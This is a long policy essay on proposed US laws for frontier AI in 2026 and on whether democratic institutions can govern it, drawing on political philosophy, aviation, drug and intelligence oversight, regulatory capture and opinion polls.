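Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with SAFE. The draft is unlikely to become law soon. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will have to start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump could veto what they pass, and the administration has said it prefers working with the companies to regulating them. Even if SAFE became law at the end of March 2027, most of it would not take effect until the end of September 2028.

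If Congress had passed a law with the same eighteen-month delay in June 2025, when OpenAI's strongest reasoning models were its o3 family, most of the law would only be coming into force now, in December 2026. Anthropic would have announced Claude Mythos Preview, chosen who could have access, and started selling Fable 5 before the tests began. The government would have had its emergency power throughout, so it could have stopped Fable 5 under a proper statute. But without evaluators inside the company, it would have known little more about the model than it did in June 2026.

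A delay is reasonable for some parts of the draft but less so for others. The regulator has to recruit people, find secure computers and write rules that will survive in court, and nobody yet has good tests for some of the worst dangers. A rushed test might miss a model's dangers and falsely reassure people. But the large developers already publish safety frameworks and report incidents in California, so they could do the same for the federal government within weeks. Congress could also let evaluators into the companies to observe from the start, and give them the power to fail a model once the standards are ready.

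### What the companies want

The frontier developers have plans of their own, and a lot of money at stake in whether Congress adopts them.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rules that build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish safety frameworks, protect their weights, report incidents and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. CAISI would become a permanent body, with access to classified computers and freedom to pay competitive salaries. Once it was ready, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release.

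CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. These terms suit OpenAI very well. A deadline is reasonable, since no company should wait indefinitely for an understaffed office. But under this plan, Congress would weaken the safety check if it underfunded CAISI, even if it never voted to change the check itself.

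Publication would have some effect, because a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would create a public record that victims' lawyers would use against it. That makes the liability rules important, but OpenAI says only that they should preserve accountability for severe harms and contain no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the scheme may depend on turning that principle into a workable legal standard. OpenAI's proposals are also in tension with its view that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, since they leave every deployment decision to the developer.

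Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but the bill it circulated to lawmakers in October disappointed many who had expected it to be tough. Ackerman objected to the leaked draft's threshold for blocking a model, which was more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), citing Politico, adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

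The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds, as does California's law, but their effect depends on how a bill uses them. In California, they help determine which risks a company must plan for and report. If they were a condition for blocking a model, officials could have to show that a disaster on that scale was likely before they could act. Anthropic had lost sales of Fable 5 because of the June directive, so it had a commercial reason to want strict conditions for blocking models, though its customers had reason to want them too. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

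Dario Amodei went much further in November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

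If Heron had appeared on 1 March, the company's researchers could not have used it to work on its successor until 30 April under the shorter wait, or 30 May under the longer one. Evaluators would have that time to look for hidden faults before Heron could pass them on. People and older models would continue the research during the wait. SAFE's 18-month delay is six to nine times as long.

Someone would have to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the regulator added the steps together. The leading company has the most to lose from a wait, because a company slightly behind can keep using its weaker model until it reaches the same threshold. Anthropic would therefore be accepting a disadvantage while it is ahead, though it would benefit from the rule if it fell behind. American law would not impose the wait on Chinese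 developers.

### What the two letters ask for

In a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to measure how much research AI is doing and to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, but they did not ask Congress to order an immediate slowdown.

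Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a September letter to the Senate that came mostly from people outside the industry. The 20 organisations that signed it ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, and the individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. The signatories made three minimum demands: that the government set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators examine models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and that states remain free to go further than Congress.

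The employees mainly worried about how fast the technology moves and whether other countries would slow down too, while the coalition wanted to settle who writes the rules in the United States. SAFE comes closest to satisfying both, although it does nothing by itself about other countries. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave state laws in place but lacks the binding standards that the coalition put first. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on frontier safety, and so would the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating when the coalition wrote to the Senate.

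A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds more directly to the employees' request, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it with the same language about pacing. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop new models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and would test whether a new model can carry out AI research alone. The bill sets no limits, but CAISI would need figures like these to set a sensible limit under SAFE or to tell whether a model was strong enough to trigger Amodei's wait.

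## Can democratic institutions govern a technology this fast and technical?

All three bills before Congress in December rely on public officials to judge frontier models and decide what to do about them. Many people doubt officials can do this well. Congress is slow, CAISI is tiny, and much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities is secret. Some critics also expect any regulator to end up serving the companies it oversees. How much these problems matter depends partly on what democratic oversight is supposed to achieve.

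### Good decisions by the wrong people

Political philosophers have given several reasons why people should have a say over those who hold power over them. John Locke argued in the 1680s that people are naturally free, so nobody may rule them without their consent. Modern versions of this argument replace individual consent with laws and elections in which citizens have an equal say, since no company or government could ask everyone affected before each model release. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that on the most important questions, officials also owe citizens reasons that people of different faiths and outlooks could accept. Evidence that a model helps amateurs attack water systems would be such a reason, unlike a president's liking for one company.

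Karl Popper thought that who rules matters less than whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. His argument applies well to AI, because nobody yet knows the right policies and somebody will have to reverse the wrong ones. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* extends this idea to companies. It treats public challenge as a check on error and exclusion, and considers how people outside an AI company could contest its decisions.

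Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even someone who accepts his description of himself would be relying on him to stay that way and on his successor to be the same.

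*Automatic Authorities*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), turns these concerns into three tests. Lazar argues that power over other people threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves, even when the powerful do good with it. Good results may outweigh that objection, but it is removed only if the right people use the power for the right ends and in the right way. The right way includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them challenge decisions and remove those who keep misbehaving.

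Lazar's example comes from the Covid pandemic. Apple and Google designed a system for phones to warn people who had been near an infected person, and chose a version that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar still finds it very odd that two companies, rather than the public health authorities of democratic countries, made this choice for everyone.

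Lazar writes mainly about automated systems, such as search engines and welfare software, but his tests also apply to decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's choice of users for Claude Mythos Preview probably served good ends, but the company lacked public authority and offered no appeal. The officials who restricted Fable 5 had authority from Congress, but their procedure was little better. Transferring a decision from a company to the state can therefore give the decision-maker public authority without improving the procedure.

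### More participation or better institutions?

*Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes four goals that people call "democratising AI": widening its use, involving more people in building it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, publishing a model's weights widens its use but puts the model beyond the reach of later public decisions.

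Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. It raises five objections to wider participation: it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy; it overlaps with existing governance; it uses up resources, which leads to injustices; it leads the public to overlook things and creates moral problems of its own; and it is the wrong response to the injustices that make people call for it.

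The objection about resources is hard to dismiss, since people with free time and strong views are the most likely to attend a consultation. The objection about overlap is weaker now, at least in the United States, where in 2026 Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law that wider participation could duplicate. On legitimacy, a model can harm people who never chose to use it, as when someone uses one to attack a hospital. That weakens a possible defense of Himmelreich, that companies, unlike states, cannot force anyone to use their products.

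In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but accept that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. Himmelreich is less hostile to democracy than his title suggests, since he wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His position is close to the case for a regulator that works under a public statute.

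### Stopping first and reviewing later

Legislatures seldom handle emergencies themselves. They usually let an official act at once and choose in advance who will review the official's decision. Congress may therefore be able to govern AI, even though its failure to agree on an AI law in 2026 makes it look too slow.

American aviation law does a good job of combining fast government action with prompt independent review. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks an airline or a pilot is dangerous, it can suspend or revoke the licence immediately. The holder then has two days to dispute the FAA's claim of an emergency before a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. On the same timetable, Anthropic would have had a first ruling on the 12 June directive by 19 June, eleven days before the Commerce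 Department lifted it.

Review works much less well when a power continues even if nobody reviews it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency a president had declared. For decades Congress hardly ever did, and presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran every year since 1979. To end an emergency, Congress also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 it voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. An emergency power over AI should therefore lapse after a few weeks unless an independent body confirms it.

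Divya Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* describes a three-way trade-off in AI policy. Market enthusiasts tend to give up safety for progress, cautious technocrats give up participation for safety, and supporters of participation give up progress. A government that issues an emergency order temporarily gives up both participation and progress, which is reasonable only when a release could do irreversible harm.

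### Who would do the checking?

Officials can regulate a company without knowing more than it does, provided the company has to prove that its product is safe. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was poor. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey kept sending the application back as incomplete. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. OpenAI's proposal to let a model go on sale if CAISI misses its deadline resembles the law that Kelsey had to work around.

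Kelsey still had pharmacologists and chemists to help her. The table compares approximate figures for 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute.

| Body | What it oversees | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Frontier models, if developers agree | A few dozen | $10 million |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors and nuclear materials | 2,800 | $900 million |
| FAA safety office | Aircraft, airlines and pilots | 7,500 | $1.8 billion |
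| FDA | Medicines, medical devices and most food | 19,000 | $7 billion |

CAISI does not need thousands of people to examine the models of about five companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is a fairer comparison, and its budget of about £66 million a year was still several times CAISI's. Congress could charge the developers, as it charges nuclear operators for nearly all of their regulator's work. A fee equal to 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $500 million, fifty times CAISI's budget in the table. Recruiting staff would be harder than raising the money, because the developers pay higher salaries.

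A regulator without enough experts ends up relying on the company's. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the aircraft certification, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. Boeing employees misled the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Evaluators who work inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, will need their own computers and tests because otherwise they may see only what the company shows them.

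### What the intelligence committees learned

Some evidence about AI has to stay secret, such as the exact steps by which a model helped someone design a weapon. Congress has half a century of experience overseeing secret work. It set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators revealed assassination plots and illegal spying on Americans. Intelligence agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress had used for its atomic energy committee in 1946.

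Intelligence agencies have not always kept legislators well enough informed to oversee them. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a handful of legislators that the National Security Agency was intercepting some communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller complained to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or outside lawyers. The New York Times revealed the surveillance to the public two years later.

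Knowing more did not always help legislators oversee intelligence agencies. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the agency was collecting telephone records in bulk but could not legally say so. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

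The Senate committee's investigation of CIA torture went better. Its staff examined more than six million pages and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages, and in 2014 the committee published a long summary despite the agency's resistance. The CIA had searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and its director apologised. Unlike Rockefeller, the committee had expert staff, access to the original documents, and a way to publish its findings.

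An AI regulator could publish its standards, its decisions and most of its reasons while keeping dangerous details secret. Roll Call reported that Representative Lori Trahan similarly wants AI safety to belong to the Commerce Department, "out in the open", not "buried inside the national security apparatus". RadicalxChange's *Why should institutions be transparent?* argues that more openness usually harms institutions that already use their authority legitimately, because it reduces trust. That may be true of a well-run agency, but outsiders need some openness to tell whether an agency is well run.

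### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Dario Amodei's November plan for a federal law "regulatory capture". Capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

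The US Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Congress began dismantling this system in 1978. The FAA, which regulated safety, remained, and few people wanted to abolish it.

Evidence is mixed on whether individual officials favor firms that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly found the reverse among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies had tended to be tougher while in government, perhaps to advertise their skill.

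Sacks is right that a large developer might benefit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, but that risk depends on whom the rules cover. Belfield argues that a threshold based on training compute would affect only a few rich companies, perhaps once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost them little compared with building the model. The rules would apply to a newcomer only once it could afford a frontier training run. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would also hurt the leading company most. Sacks's charge would be stronger against a law that let existing developers help decide who gets a licence, as airlines could by arguing against new competitors before the Board.

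A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a rule and still be right about the danger. Congress can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by limiting officials' ability to take jobs at the companies they regulate, publishing the evidence behind decisions, and letting outside groups challenge lenient rulings as well as strict ones.

### People without a vote

The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Most supporters of democracy don't want to go that far, and most people would reject a worldwide vote on local roads. But such a vote is less absurd for an AI model that people can use to attack computers in any country.

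The few countries and companies that control the chips and data for advanced models also dominate the debate about governing them, according to Just Security's *Introduction to Symposium*. Other countries can regulate what companies sell to their citizens, as the EU does. Such rules give Europeans some influence over the chatbots they use, but can't stop an attacker in another country from using a model that the EU has banned.

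An American law would not represent people in other countries, even if most Americans supported it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear AI's future effects more. If American voters slow AI down, people in poorer countries may wait longer for medical advice or tutoring they want, without having been asked.

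Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check countries' safety rules and also promote access to AI and a share of the benefits. Countries that refused could not import the most advanced chips. The proposal would give other governments a say, though many of them are not democratic. Until such a body exists, the United States could at least warn foreign users before cutting them off and let them object. This would take little effort and would have been useful in June.

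### Assemblies and company experiments

Some people want to ask the public directly, through citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear experts and debate before voting. Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, and in April 2017 it voted to replace the constitutional ban. Parliament held a referendum in May 2018, and two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban.

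France had less success. From October 2019 its climate convention brought together 150 people, who made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the enthusiasm for deliberation and selection by lot, and proposes studying lasting groups of citizens who shape collective behaviour instead. The French case supports this criticism, because lobbyists and campaigners keep working after a convention disbands.

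AI companies have run their own experiments. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, consider two of them promising first steps:

- In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They cast more than 38,000 votes, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the rules for its commercial model.
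- Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta decided for itself what to do with their views.

OpenAI paid ten outside teams $100,000 each in the same year to develop methods for collecting public input. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticizes such projects, in which the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs based on 12 interviews with practitioners and experts, also warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults people mainly to look good.

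Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* lists the rejection of unwanted proposals as a benefit of good participation. None of these experiments gave the public power to stop a release. An assembly would be too slow for that anyway, but it could advise Congress on questions that change more slowly, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research.

### What Americans told pollsters

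Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the Associated Press-NORC poll. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same share in February, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked about feelings in June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about both safety rules and speed. The table shortens the questions slightly.

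| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, from Labow | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or are you not sure? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
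| Pew Research Center, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | More concerned 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which of four options on pace should US companies follow? | Stop until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

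Survey wording makes some difference. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly differed from AP-NORC's. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, asked who should decide on the development of advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

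The majority includes most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%), according to AP-NORC. Fear that AI might end humanity has become more partisan. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, but by 2026 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

These majorities give elected officials a good reason to consider slowing AI down, and officials who refuse should explain why to the public. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. His fear about China deserves an answer, but self-policing relies on the leaders of AI companies, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them.

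Whether slowing down would make AI safer is a question of fact, so a majority cannot settle it. The polls also don't settle how much slower development should be, or whether the United States should slow down alone. Some policies would be unfair even with majority support. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that finds out what most people value and pushes everyone else to conform. A majority that dislikes chatbots has no right to stop other adults from using one to write poems, though it may stop the release of an AI system that endangers strangers.

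The answers in the table also don't amount to support for state ownership. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Politicians may in any case lose few votes over AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.
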